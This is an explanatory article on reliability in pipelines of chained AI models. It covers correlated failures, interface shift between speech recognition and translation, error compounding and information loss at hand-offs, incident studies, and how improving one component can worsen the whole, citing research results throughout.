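Shared errors are especially harmful when a pipeline detects errors by checking whether two models disagree. In the network test, the two classifiers agreed on 57% of the combined system's errors, so comparing their outputs would not have flagged those errors.

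A less correlated backup is not always better, because its own failure rate matters too. Suppose the recogniser fails on 10% of recordings. If the backup also fails on 10%, and the correlation between their failures is 0.4, then 4.6% of recordings are left without a good transcript. A backup with twice the failure rate (20%) and half the correlation (0.2) leaves 4.4%, only slightly fewer.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with 15 language models that judged whether claims were true. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). With another type of classifier, the share was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9% against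 8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking the models' families.

Changing the learning method is no more dependable. McDonnell and colleagues replaced the nearest-neighbour classifier with a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the classes. The correlation with the forest's errors fell from 0.61 to 0.52 on the network data but rose from 0.28 to 0.70 on the hospital data.

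Adding more models quickly brings diminishing returns. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of k models as k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only about 2.6. The panel of nine was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone.

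Diversity helps when the models are about equally good. Chen compared three answers from different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best single model, and the mixed group was correct about 2.7 percentage points more often. When Chen combined models of unequal quality, a majority vote of three was on average less accurate than the best of the three, and 10 points less accurate on the harder questions.

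The most direct way to compare candidate backups is to run each one on the cases that the main component gets wrong and count how many it gets right. For a speech recogniser, that means collecting recordings it transcribed wrongly in actual use and giving them to the candidates. The candidate that transcribes the most of these correctly also has the lowest rate of joint failure, however strongly its errors correlate with the main component's.

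Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a rough substitute for that test that doesn't require correct answers. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended questions and measured how much better two models' answers compress together than apart, which indicates how many patterns the texts share. Models whose answers had less in common tended to share fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests, though the association was modest. Groups of five models chosen for having less in common gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups.

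Even a backup that fails in different cases is useful only if the system can tell which output to trust. In a pool of 15 models, Chen found that the best one answered 92.3% of questions correctly, while for 96.7% of questions at least one model was right. A program trained to pick the right model for each question achieved about 9% of the possible improvement, too little to distinguish from zero. None of three more elaborate programs did better.

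## Why does a model score differently once another model feeds it?

A component's failure rate, which we have so far treated as fixed, depends on its inputs, and in a pipeline those inputs come from another model. The translator in the running example was tested on clean text, but it receives transcripts with misheard words, missing punctuation and abandoned sentences. Interface shift is the difference between the inputs a component was trained or tested on and the inputs its upstream models send it.

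*PiDA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a pipeline that turns Vietnamese speech into English text. One translator was given the same test sentences as correct transcripts, as transcripts from the speech recogniser PhoWhisper, and as transcripts from a weaker recogniser, wav2vec2. On BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how much of a translation's wording matches a human translation, it scored 33.0 with the correct transcripts, 26.3 with PhoWhisper's and 22.4 with wav2vec2's. Only the transcripts changed, so they must have caused the drop.

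### Two ways a bad transcript does harm

The translator may handle an unfamiliar input badly. If a full stop is missing, for example, it may attach a phrase to the wrong sentence. Even if it translates a wrong transcript perfectly, the system's output is still wrong. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2023) separate these two effects in *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules*, and note that they can make error margins calculated for the downstream model alone wrong for the whole system.

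In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the recogniser transcribed the Vietnamese word for "little" as a similar-sounding word for "useful". The translator then produced "break up usefully or without effect", where the speaker meant "with little or no effect". The translator correctly translated the word it received, so a test of the translator alone on that transcript would not have counted this as an error.

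Developers can separate the translator's own mistakes from those it inherits from the speech recogniser by showing a bilingual judge the transcript and the translation without the recording. Any mistake the judge finds is the translator's own. If the judge finds none but the translation doesn't match the recording, the translator inherited the error. Better training can reduce the translator's own mistakes on messy text, but inherited errors require a better recogniser or a translator that can guess what the speaker said.

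Even a perfect transcript of natural speech can differ from the text a translation model was trained on. In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026) tested translation systems on 80 excerpts from telephone conversations, chosen for their many hesitations and corrections. False starts and self-repairs caused most of the loss in quality, while fillers such as "uh" caused little. Some speech recognisers leave all of these out of the transcript, which makes it more like the translator's training data but leaves the translator unable to convey that the speaker hesitated.

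Comparing a component's results on good and bad upstream outputs can exaggerate the effect of interface shift. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, reports such a comparison for the pipeline used to build it. In one part of that pipeline, the final judging step had an error rate of 31.4% when the earlier steps were correct and 47.5% when they were not. However, the errors clustered in certain papers, and a difficult paper can cause errors in both the earlier steps and the judging step. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing correct and flawed transcripts of the same sentences. Interface shift also need not be the main source of errors. Most upstream outputs in the benchmark's pipeline were good, so only 15.7% of the judging step's errors (counted in words) came from cases with an upstream fault.

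### A failure rate for each kind of input

Software engineers faced this problem long before pipelines of learned models were common. A manufacturer can publish a mechanical part's life expectancy, which holds as long as the part stays within certain physical conditions. A software component has no such figure, because its reliability depends on the inputs it receives, and its developer doesn't know what system it will be used in.

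Hamlet, Mason and Woit (2000), in *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, propose that the developer should divide the possible inputs into regions and publish a failure rate for each. Whoever builds the system then works out how often inputs from each region will occur. If region i has failure rate f_i and makes up a share h_i of the inputs, the component's reliability is

R = h_1 × (1 − f_1) + … + h_n × (1 − f_n)

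Suppose a translator handles 99% of easy sentences and 60% of hard ones acceptably. If 95% of its inputs are easy, its reliability is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60, or 97.1%. If only 80% are easy, its reliability is 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.60, or 91.2%. The change in inputs alone roughly triples the failure rate, from 2.95% to 8.8%.

In a chain, the upstream component determines these shares. Let s_ij be the fraction of inputs in the upstream component's region i that it turns into outputs in the downstream component's region j. The share of downstream inputs in region j is then

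k_j = h_1 × s_1j + … + h_n × s_nj

Suppose the recogniser produces a hard transcript from 2% of quiet recordings and 32% of noisy ones. In an office where 90% of recordings are quiet, 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.32 = 5% of the transcripts the translator receives are hard. On a street where only 40% are quiet, the share is 0.40 × 0.02 + 0.60 × 0.32 = 20%. Moving the system from the office to the street therefore lowers the translator's reliability from 97.1% to 91.2%. Replacing the recogniser could also lower it, because the fractions s_ij would change.

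An upstream component can also make the next one more reliable. In an example from Hamlet and colleagues, the second component fails on 10% of inputs that are zero or negative, on 2% of those above 100, and on none in between. A test that drew numbers evenly from the whole permitted range would put its reliability at about 94%. But the first component computes square roots, so it never sends a negative number and almost never a zero, which raises the second component's reliability to 98.5%. An upstream component can also lower the next one's reliability, even to zero. If it sends mostly inputs on which the downstream component fails, that component will fail most of the time despite an excellent test score.

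Hamlet and colleagues multiply the two components' reliabilities to get the reliability of the chain. This assumes that the components fail independently once the mix of inputs is right. They concede that this is not quite true, since a faulty first component also sends the second one the wrong mix. Their printed result for the example, 0.883, is an arithmetic error; the correct figure is about 0.981.

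The method has a practical advantage over an end-to-end test because it needs fewer reference answers. To find the shares k_j, a developer runs the recogniser on recordings from actual use and sorts the transcripts into regions, which requires no reference translations. But Hamlet and colleagues admit that this is already most of the work of a small end-to-end test, and suggest that it may be worth running the rest of the system too and checking its final outputs.

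### Where the theory strains for learned models

The developer of a tax program can take input regions, such as single and married taxpayers, from its specification. A translation model has no such list, so its developer could sort sentences by length, topic or grammar but might not think of a region for misheard words. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the damage from each kind of recognition error and found that an extra or missing word did more damage to the translation than a wrong one. Yet regions based on these errors would be hard to use, because nobody can tell from a transcript alone that a fluent sentence contains the wrong word.

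The theory also assumes that all inputs within a region are equally likely. This does no harm if the component fails at about the same rate throughout the region. Otherwise, the published rate can be misleading even when the developer measured it accurately. Suppose half the hard sentences in the translator's test had missing commas and half had misheard names, and the translator got 90% of the first kind right and 30% of the second, or 60% overall. If a recogniser always gets the commas right but often mishears names, the translator will succeed on only 30% of the hard sentences it receives. With 20% hard sentences, its reliability is then 85.2% instead of the predicted 91.2%.

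Smaller regions would reduce this problem, but a learned model can give different answers to two inputs that a person can hardly tell apart. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) therefore adapt the approach to classifiers by using regions so small that every input in one should have the same correct label. They estimate the proportion of inputs in each region that the classifier gets wrong, then weight these estimates by how often inputs from each region occur in use. This method is easier to apply to sensor readings than to sentences, since changing one word can change the correct translation.

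### When one mistake leads to another

In longer chains, interface shift can build up, because a component that receives a strange input may produce an even stranger output. The best-developed theory of this comes from imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's decisions from recordings. A model that learns to steer from a good driver's recordings sees almost no examples of a car near the edge of the road, so it never learns how to get back if a small mistake takes it there. Imitation learning usually involves one model acting many times rather than several models in a row, but the input at each step also depends on earlier outputs.

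Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the resulting errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal version of the argument. Suppose the model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as everything before it went well, and there are T steps. The probability that its first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. In the worst case, the model is lost from then on and gets all of the remaining T − t + 1 steps wrong, counting step t itself. Adding up the possibilities for t gives

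expected number of mistakes ≤ ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε × T × (T + 1) / 2

With an error rate of 1% per step, the expected number of mistakes is at most 0.55 in 10 steps, 2.1 in 20 and 8.2 in 40, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the limit. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected numbers would be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

This result counts the mistakes at every step, so it is easy to misapply to pipelines, whose users often see only the final output. That output can be wrong only if at least one stage makes a mistake, which has a probability of at most T × ε, the same limit as in the serial law. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) finds the same pattern for steps that share no parameters, as in a chain of separately trained models. The loss grows in proportion to the number of steps if the total at stake is fixed, and with the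 square of that number if every step adds to the total. A self-driving car is in the second situation, since each second off the road adds more danger.

Foster and colleagues show that one factor of T disappears in both cases if a single model with the same parameters acts at every step, at least when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. There is then only one model to learn, however many steps it takes. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss did not grow with the length of the task. But this result requires a model that can represent the expert's behaviour. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that without this condition, no efficient training method can reduce the growth of errors beyond a certain limit.

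Errors also grow more slowly if the system can recover from them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) defines u as the most that one wrong step can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The total extra loss is at most u × T × ε, which is 0.4 when u = 2, T = 20 steps and the error rate ε is 1%. If recovery were impossible, u could be as large as T, and the growth would be quadratic again. In Bu and colleagues' chain for mathematical word problems, showing the later stages the original problem made this kind of recovery easier.

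In this second limit, however, ε is the error rate on the inputs that the model's own earlier outputs lead to, which a test on the expert's inputs doesn't measure. Ross and colleagues describe one way to keep this rate low, which they call forward training. The developer trains a model for the first step, runs it, trains a model for the second step on the resulting inputs, and so on until the last step. They consider this impractical for tasks with a great many steps, but most pipelines have only a few stages.

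### Training the downstream model on realistic inputs

In the speech pipeline, forward training means running the recogniser on recordings and training the translator on the resulting transcripts. Each transcript, errors included, is paired with a correct translation of what the speaker said. The translator can therefore learn to cope with messy text and undo some common recognition errors.

Nguyen and colleagues compared several versions of this remedy, using about 3,000 Vietnamese sentences with English translations. These are the BLEU scores on the test sentences:

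| Training text | Tested on correct transcripts | Tested on PhoWhisper's | Tested on wav2vec2's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct transcripts only | 33.04 | 26.25 | 22.40 |
| Recogniser transcripts only | 32.00 | 28.06 | 23.65 |
| Correct and recogniser transcripts | 33.09 | 27.43 | 22.96 |
| Correct text and random errors | 33.13 | 27.45 | 22.77 |
| Correct text and similar-sounding errors | 33.72 | 28.29 | 23.18 |

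Training only on real transcripts raised the score by 1.8 points with PhoWhisper and 1.25 with wav2vec2, but lowered the score on correct text by about one point. Simulated errors gave the largest gain with PhoWhisper, 2.04 points. Nguyen and colleagues made these errors by selecting words in the correct text at the rate at which real recognisers get them wrong, then deleting some and replacing each of the others with one of the five syllables that sounded most similar. After this training, the translator correctly wrote "with little or no effect" in the example above, even though the transcript still contained the word for "useful".

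Simulated errors have the advantage of requiring only text and some statistics about the recogniser's errors, not recordings with translations. But they have to be realistic. Random substitutions helped less than similar-sounding ones, and errors written by a large language model brought no clear improvement.

The remedy also leaves most of the gap. With PhoWhisper, the translator scored 5.4 points lower on the recogniser's transcripts than on correct ones, down from 6.8. With wav2vec2, the gap hardly changed, from 10.6 to 10.5, because the translator improved almost as much on correct text. Probably no translator could close the gap completely, since a bad enough transcript no longer contains what the speaker said. The experiment covers one translator and one set of sentences, so the size of the gains may differ in other systems.

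### Why the upstream outputs should be held out

Training a translator on a recogniser's real transcripts can make it rely too heavily on its input if the transcripts come from recordings the recogniser was trained on. A recogniser usually does much better on those recordings than on new ones, so the transcripts will have unrealistically few errors.

The standard solution is to divide the recordings into, say, ten parts and train ten recognisers, each on nine of the parts. Each recogniser then transcribes the part it hasn't seen, so every transcript comes from a model that did not train on that recording. *Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformer Sequence-to-sequence Model* (2019) used this method to produce training data for a second model that corrects a recogniser's transcripts. The second model largely memorised the resulting 281,000 sentences, so the researchers had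 to create more errors by disturbing the recogniser while it ran and by cutting small pieces out of the audio.

The held-out parts must also be fully separate from the training data. *DeCo* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) forecasts traffic with separate models for the number of vehicles, their speed and the share of time they occupy the road, and a further model corrects the three forecasts. The correcting model was trained on held-out forecasts. Because the examples cover overlapping stretches of time, the researchers divided the data into continuous blocks and removed any training examples that overlapped with the held-out block. With speech, the equivalent precaution would be to keep all of one person's recordings in the same part, so that the held-out recordings contain no voices the recogniser was trained on.

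The training data is usually divided into ten parts, but Agić and Schluter (2017), in *How (not) to train a dependency parser*, found that a different division worked better. They tested the method on 26 languages, using one model to label words as nouns, verbs and so on and another to analyse sentences from those labels. One reason to expect such differences is that each of the ten upstream models trains on less data than the final one, so its errors do not exactly match those the downstream model will receive.

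Training the downstream model on held-out outputs may not help if the upstream model does about equally well on data it has seen and on new data. In *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (2026), a large general model predicts people's choices, such as how they will travel, and a second model builds on its predictions. Training the second model on held-out predictions lowered its accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points in all five comparisons.

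### The cost of adapting to one upstream model

A translator that has adapted to one recogniser's mistakes may be less suited to another's. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the translator trained only on real transcripts from the recogniser became worse at translating correct ones. If the developers replaced the recogniser with a nearly perfect one, the translator trained without recognition errors would work better. An update can therefore harm the pipeline even when it makes the upstream model more accurate. To avoid this, the developers would have to produce new transcripts and retrain the translator for every new version of the recogniser. A company that buys its recogniser from a cloud provider may not know when the version changes.

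Mixing correct text into the training data makes the translator less dependent on one recogniser, though in this experiment it also reduced the gain from real transcripts. Simulated errors offered a better trade-off, since the same translator improved with both recognisers and on correct text. But both recognisers tended to confuse similar-sounding words, and a future recogniser might make different kinds of errors.

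## How much is lost where one model hands over to the next?

Training a translation model on realistic transcripts can prepare it for misheard words, but it can't restore what a transcript leaves out. If two recordings produce the same transcript, the model can't tell them apart. *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise* (Sperber and Paulik, 2020) gives the example "this is my niece, Lucy". The speaker's intonation shows whether Lucy is the niece or the person being spoken to, and Japanese needs a different sentence for each.

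This limits how accurate the translator can be. Suppose Lucy is the niece in 70% of the recordings with that transcript, and nothing else in the conversation shows which reading is correct. If the translator receives only the transcript, its best strategy is to always choose the niece reading, which is wrong 30% of the time no matter how large or well trained the translator is.

Sperber and Paulik also write down what an ideal system would calculate. If X is the recording, S a possible transcript and T a possible translation, then

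P(T | X) = the sum, over all S, of P(S | X) × P(T | S, X)

An ideal speech translation system weighs every possible transcript S by its probability and uses both S and the recording X to produce the translation T. The usual pipeline replaces P(T | S, X) with P(T | S), so tone of voice has no influence on the translation. It also keeps only the most probable transcript.

Suppose the recogniser gives "the ether in Palencia" a probability of 0.40, "the weather in Palencia" 0.35 and "the whether in Palencia" 0.25. A good translator would produce the same German from the last two, since "whether" is probably a misspelling of "weather". The correct translation therefore has a total probability of 0.60, but the pipeline passes on "the ether in Palencia" because it is the most probable single transcript.

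### An experiment on the interface alone

In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a pipeline loses when each stage receives only the previous stage's message. They did not deliberately introduce any errors. A language model solved mathematics problems in four stages. The first stage listed the problem's quantities and its question, a later one wrote the expressions to compute, and the last gave the answer in a fixed format.

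Bu and colleagues ran the pipeline in two versions. In the strict version, each stage after the first received only the previous stage's output. In the other, each stage also received the original problem. Both versions used the same model, stages, instructions and limit on output length, so the difference in accuracy comes from withholding the original problem from the later stages. They call this difference the decomposition tax.

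The largest loss was 40.5 percentage points, for Google's Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The model solved 15.0% of them in the strict pipeline, where not every stage could see the problem, and 55.5% when every stage could. It solved 79.5% in a single call without a pipeline, so letting every stage see the problem closed about 63% of the gap between the strict pipeline and the single call.

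The experiment covered 21 downloadable models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, using 200 problems for each combination of model, pipeline and benchmark. One model could not handle long enough texts for the four-stage pipeline comparison. Of the other 20, 17 had an accuracy loss clearly above zero on MATH-500, and 16 did on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with awkward numbers. Newer models lost accuracy too. Gemma 4 12B solved 86.5% of MATH-500 in a single call but only 45.0% in the strict pipeline, 37.0 points lower than when every stage could see the problem.

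To test whether longer inputs helped for some reason unrelated to their content, Bu and colleagues gave the stages a placebo, a copy of the problem with at most one word left and the rest blanked out. The placebo added at least 60% as many tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) as the real problem did. With the placebo, all three models' accuracy fell by half a point to one point. Showing half of the words recovered almost no accuracy, presumably because a problem with half its words missing is seldom solvable.

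The placebo test used only GSM-Hard, not MATH-500, where the largest loss occurred. Bu and colleagues also did not give the strict pipeline extra computation to use in another way, such as making a second attempt.

### What the message keeps

The loss depended heavily on the instruction given to a single stage. A condensing instruction called for "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked", while a preserving instruction also called for "every relationship stated between them". If Anna is three times as old as Ben, who is 12, a condensed message might contain only the numbers 3 and 12 and the question of Anna's age. The next stage would have to guess whether to add or multiply.

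Bu and colleagues combined the two instructions with two styles of writing in a three-stage pipeline. These are the points of accuracy that Gemma 3 12B lost on MATH-500:

| Content of the message | Written as prose | Written as a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |

Asking for the relationships reduced the loss from lists on all nine models tested with this benchmark. Some of the loss came from the instructions' mathematical wording, which suits some problems badly. Removing that wording reduced the loss from condensed lists by 11.5 to 35 points in the three-stage pipeline, but after a similar change to a four-stage pipeline, the loss remained on four of five models.

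A transcript keeps most of the words, but many search pipelines include a step that shortens passages, and the developers of that step may not know which details the answer will need.

### Where to put the original back

Showing the original input again to just one stage can help nearly as much as showing it to every stage, but the choice of stage matters. Bu and colleagues tested a four-stage pipeline in which the second stage sent a condensed list to the third. Showing the problem to the third stage raised Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.5 points, compared with 25.0 points from showing it to every stage. Showing it to the second stage instead lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

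Showing the problem to the third stage worked better than showing it to the second for all seven models on both benchmarks. On MATH-500, showing it to the second stage was worse than no repair for all seven. However well the second stage understands the problem, it still has to pass on a condensed list.

Bu and colleagues also proposed a rule that a stage receiving a condensed message loses accuracy if it is allowed only to write down expressions, but not if it is allowed to reason step by step. They fixed their predictions before running two new pipelines. Four of the predictions distinguished this rule from a simpler one based only on the message. The rule failed on three of them, and the fourth could not count for or against it.

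In one of the new pipelines, the stage that was free to reason gained between 3.5 and 46 points from seeing the problem, while the restricted stage gained between 1 and 9. Reasoning did not make up for the missing facts. Without a reliable rule for predicting the gain, developers have to measure it by showing the original input to one stage at a time.

Every stage used the same model, so the experiment measured loss at the interface without the effects of separate training. A chain of separately trained models could lose more, because one developer's model may misread another's style. The loss may also be unusually large in mathematics, where one missing relationship can ruin an answer. It was smaller in all four comparisons on a puzzle about the last letters of words, though these covered only two models. Even with the problem restored, the pipeline beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons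 in the main four-stage design.

### Summaries of summaries

More can disappear when each stage summarises the previous stage's summary. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the players had to discover. A language model either played eight rounds and remembered everything, or was split into a chain of eight fresh copies that played one round each, with each copy leaving the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models tested did worse in the chain. After eight rounds, a chain typically reached the level a single player reached after about four.

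Liu then changed what the note-writers could read. These are the average scores, out of 5, for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in the later rounds of the ten games where its loss was greatest:

| What the next player receives | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A note based on the full record of all rounds so far | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Nothing new, because the same player continues | 4.24 |

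Replacing the player did not lower the score. A single compression to 300 characters lowered it by about 0.8 points, and repeated compression lowered it by another 1.8. Some rules became clear only after several rounds, and a writer who had seen only one round could not tell which observations would matter later.

Asking for a different kind of note, such as a ledger of confirmed and open points, made little difference. Raising the limit to 1,500 characters brought the score to 3.83. Giving the writers the full record keeps the notes short, but someone has to store the record and the writers have to process it each time. As in Bu and colleagues' experiment, each chain used the same model at every step.

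### Losses with and without a broken format

Sometimes the software connecting two components discards information itself. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) examines a language model that diagnoses computer faults using analysis tools. The connecting software cut off long tool results at a fixed length. Over 720 runs, it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, even though the longest input filled less than 6% of the space available to the model. The results always listed their contents in the same order, so the same parts kept being lost. One list reached the model in 4.7% of the cut results, and another in 99.3%.

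In a controlled experiment, the damage barely showed in the final answers. The model named the faulty process in all 15 runs with the cut and in 14 of 15 without it, but with the cut it needed a median of 68 tool calls instead of 53. The process was the busiest one on the machine, so it also appeared in other results. On a recording from a real system, where the fault was less obvious, the model was right in none of five runs with the cut and three of six without it. These samples are small, but the results are consistent with the idea that lost information does the most harm when it is available nowhere else.

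A simple format check would have caught all of these cuts, because each one left invalid JSON, a standard notation for passing data between programs. Other losses leave the format intact. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) prepared 60 cases based on American consumers' complaints about financial companies. Each case came in four versions: one with the full evidence, one shortened, one with parts missing and one with conflicting information. The model GLM-5.2 made a decision on each version, audited that decision and then handled the escalation, in 720 planned calls.

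When the evidence was degraded, every stage fell to zero on Rahman's measure of success. Yet the share of outputs with a valid format rose at each stage, from between 42% and 52% with the full evidence to between 53% and 88%. A developer who monitored only the format would have concluded that the pipeline had improved.

That zero depends on how the experiment defined success. An output counted as successful only if its format was valid and the model itself gave a positive verdict on validity. The model never gave a positive verdict with degraded evidence, which may have been the right response, and no person checked its verdicts. The rate of valid formats was also low with full evidence, which left unusual room for improvement, and the experiment used only one model and one run. The result supports the conclusion that a valid format is poor evidence of adequate content, but not a general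 estimate of how often pipelines fail.

The audit stage reported a problem in all 141 of its validly formatted outputs on degraded cases, while the escalation stage reported a recovery in none of its 112. Rahman did not test whether retrieving the missing evidence would have helped.

### Failures reported from working systems

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 incidents from systems with at least two interacting AI components. They took 97 from the public issue trackers and incident reports of 12 open-source projects, and 53 from anonymised company reports. They included only incidents that had a documented cause and had either affected users or triggered an alert to the engineer on duty.

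They sorted the incidents into 23 types of failure in five groups:

| Where the failure began | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Retrieval of documents | 38 |
| Generation of text | 31 |
| Use of tools | 29 |
| Coordination of the components | 28 |
| Data formats and other integration problems | 24 |

At one company, a scheduled job re-indexed a document collection with a new model for turning text into vectors, but the old model still converted users' queries. The search system kept returning documents, most likely irrelevant ones, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user complained. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong outputs while passing every health check. These failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

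Developers can't use these counts to estimate how often pipelines fail, because the counts leave out successful runs and any failures that nobody noticed or explained. The public reports come mostly from users of two software frameworks, and the company reports come from a few organisations. Paul and Nandy attribute one failed comparison to a change from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001, but this can't be right as told, because the usual 64-bit number format stores both as the same number.

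They also built a six-component test system and injected faults, running each scenario 100 times with and without each safeguard. Quality checks on intermediate outputs caught 73% of the silent failures. Strict definitions of the data allowed at each interface prevented 92% of the integration failures. Systems with three or more safeguards recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only unstructured monitoring.

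The results show that the safeguards can work, but the percentages probably overstate their benefit. Paul and Nandy took the faults from their own list of 23, so the designers already had these problems in mind. The comparison system lacked even automatic retries, which they acknowledge are a common precaution. A team that already takes ordinary precautions should expect a smaller gain, and a different system might have quite different faults.

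### What each repair costs

Passing the original input to the downstream model can restore everything the upstream model's message left out. In Bu and colleagues' experiments, this increased the total number of tokens by a median of 17%. But the downstream model must be able to read the original input, and a text translator, for example, cannot process a recording.

A model that receives both the recording and the transcript may still ignore the recording. In *Listening or Reading?*, Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues (2025) had a single model transcribe English speech and then translate the transcript, with or without access to the recording. When they replaced parts of the transcript with fluent but wrong text, translation quality fell almost equally fast with and without the recording. They then trained a version in which a quarter of the speech-translation examples contained corrupted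 transcripts. With the recording available, this version hardly deteriorated even when 30% of the words were wrong, and it translated no worse than before when no errors were inserted. This training requires recordings paired with translations, which are scarce.

Access to the recording helped much less with tone of voice. On pairs of sentences that differed only in emphasis, the retrained model matched both translations to the emphasis 17.7% of the time, compared with 15.4% when it translated from the transcript alone (ties counted as half). It may be easier to mark the emphasis explicitly. In *StressTransfer* (2025), a pipeline that passes word stress from one model to the next preserved emphasis in translated speech better than leading commercial models, according to four human judges.

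A speech recogniser can pass on several candidate transcripts to preserve some alternative interpretations of the speech without sending the recording. Min, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *When End-to-End is Overkill* that a recogniser's top candidate contained 92.0% of the words in the correct transcript, and its top 20 together contained 95.5%. Among the top five, the first candidate led to the best translation only 45% of the time. Using the alternatives could therefore improve translation, but 4.5% of the correct words appeared in none of the 20.

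The translator also has to pick the right words from the list. In the same experiments, giving it five candidates raised its BLEU score only from 36.8 to 36.9, far below the 40.2 it scored with correct transcripts. The method became effective only when Min and colleagues lined up the candidates so that matching words were in the same positions.

Probabilities help the translator choose among candidate transcripts. In *Jointly Trained Transformers models for Spoken Language Translation* (2020), translations were worse with several unscored candidates than with a single transcript, but better when the candidates had scores. A lattice, a network of alternative words that stores shared stretches only once, is more compact than a list of candidates, but most ready-made translators can't take one as input. *Lattice Transformer for Speech Translation* (2019) adapts the translator to lattices with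 a new way of weighting the words and their scores.

Developers can also use a language model to merge several recognisers' transcripts into one. In *KIT's Offline Speech Translation and Instruction Following Submission for IWSLT 2025* (2025), the merged transcripts were no more accurate than those of the individual recognisers, but they led to clearly better translations. The translator needed no changes, though the system had to run several recognisers and the merging model for every recording.

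Checks at the interface require fewer resources and work with components that developers cannot change. In Paul and Nandy's test system, checking data types took 5 to 15 milliseconds per interface, and checking content quality added a median of 120 milliseconds per request. The type check would pass "the ether near Plasencia" because it is valid text. A content check might flag the phrase, but it could not supply the right words.

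Asking another model to repair a transcript that may be wrong can leave it with more errors. In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025), a language model corrected transcripts of people with speech disorders. On one set of recordings, it raised the word error rate from 10.83% to 20.01% by changing words that were already right. When it also received the recogniser's confidence in each word, the rate was 10.58%, slightly better than with no correction. In a live conversation, the system could instead ask the speaker to repeat the sentence when confidence is low, which takes a few seconds but provides a new recording.

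## Can improving one component make the whole worse?

Improving one component can make the whole worse, with or without retraining. A downstream model that has adapted to an upstream model's mistakes, as the translator had to its recogniser's, may do worse with a more accurate upstream model until the developers retrain it. For example, if a distance estimator always reads 10% too high and a braking model has learned to allow for this, switching to an accurate estimator makes the car brake too early.

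Replacing an upstream model with one that does better on its own test can leave at least one downstream model doing worse than before, even after developers retrain every downstream model on the new outputs. The tests are the same before and after the change. Wu and colleagues, who gave the first detailed account of such cases, call them self-defeating improvements.

Engineers know that learned models are hard to change one at a time. In 2015, Sculley and colleagues described this entanglement as "changing anything changes everything". *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) credits them with the point that improving one model in an entangled system can make the system less accurate. Wu and colleagues explain how this can happen even after retraining.

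### Where the downstream error comes from

Wu and colleagues divide the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts. For the recogniser and translator, these are:

- **Upstream error:** the gap between the best possible speech translation system and the best translator anyone could build on this recogniser's transcripts.
- **Approximation error:** the further loss because the developers' chosen type of translation model cannot represent that best translator.
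- **Estimation error:** the further loss because limited data and imperfect training don't produce the best model of the chosen type.

Suppose the best possible system would fail on 4% of recordings, and the upstream error adds 5 percentage points, the approximation error 2 and the third error 4. The pipeline then fails on 15%. If a new recogniser reduced the upstream error to 4 points but raised the approximation error to 5, the pipeline would fail on 17%.

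The upstream error itself can rise if the upstream test measures the wrong things. Word error rate counts a missing "the" as heavily as a missing "not", so a new recogniser can make fewer errors overall but more that change the meaning. The test may also omit distinctions that matter downstream. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an image model learns to tell cats from dogs. A new version might do this better by representing all dogs almost identically, which would ruin a downstream model that identifies breeds.

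*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found a similar mismatch in language-model agents that plan before they act. With DeepSeek-V4, the planning method with the highest-rated plans (2.84) succeeded in 64% of tasks, while a method with lower-rated plans (2.53) succeeded in 91%. Across individual tasks, the correlation between plan quality and success was at most 0.181. A developer who chose a planning method by the quality of its plans could easily pick one that succeeds less often.

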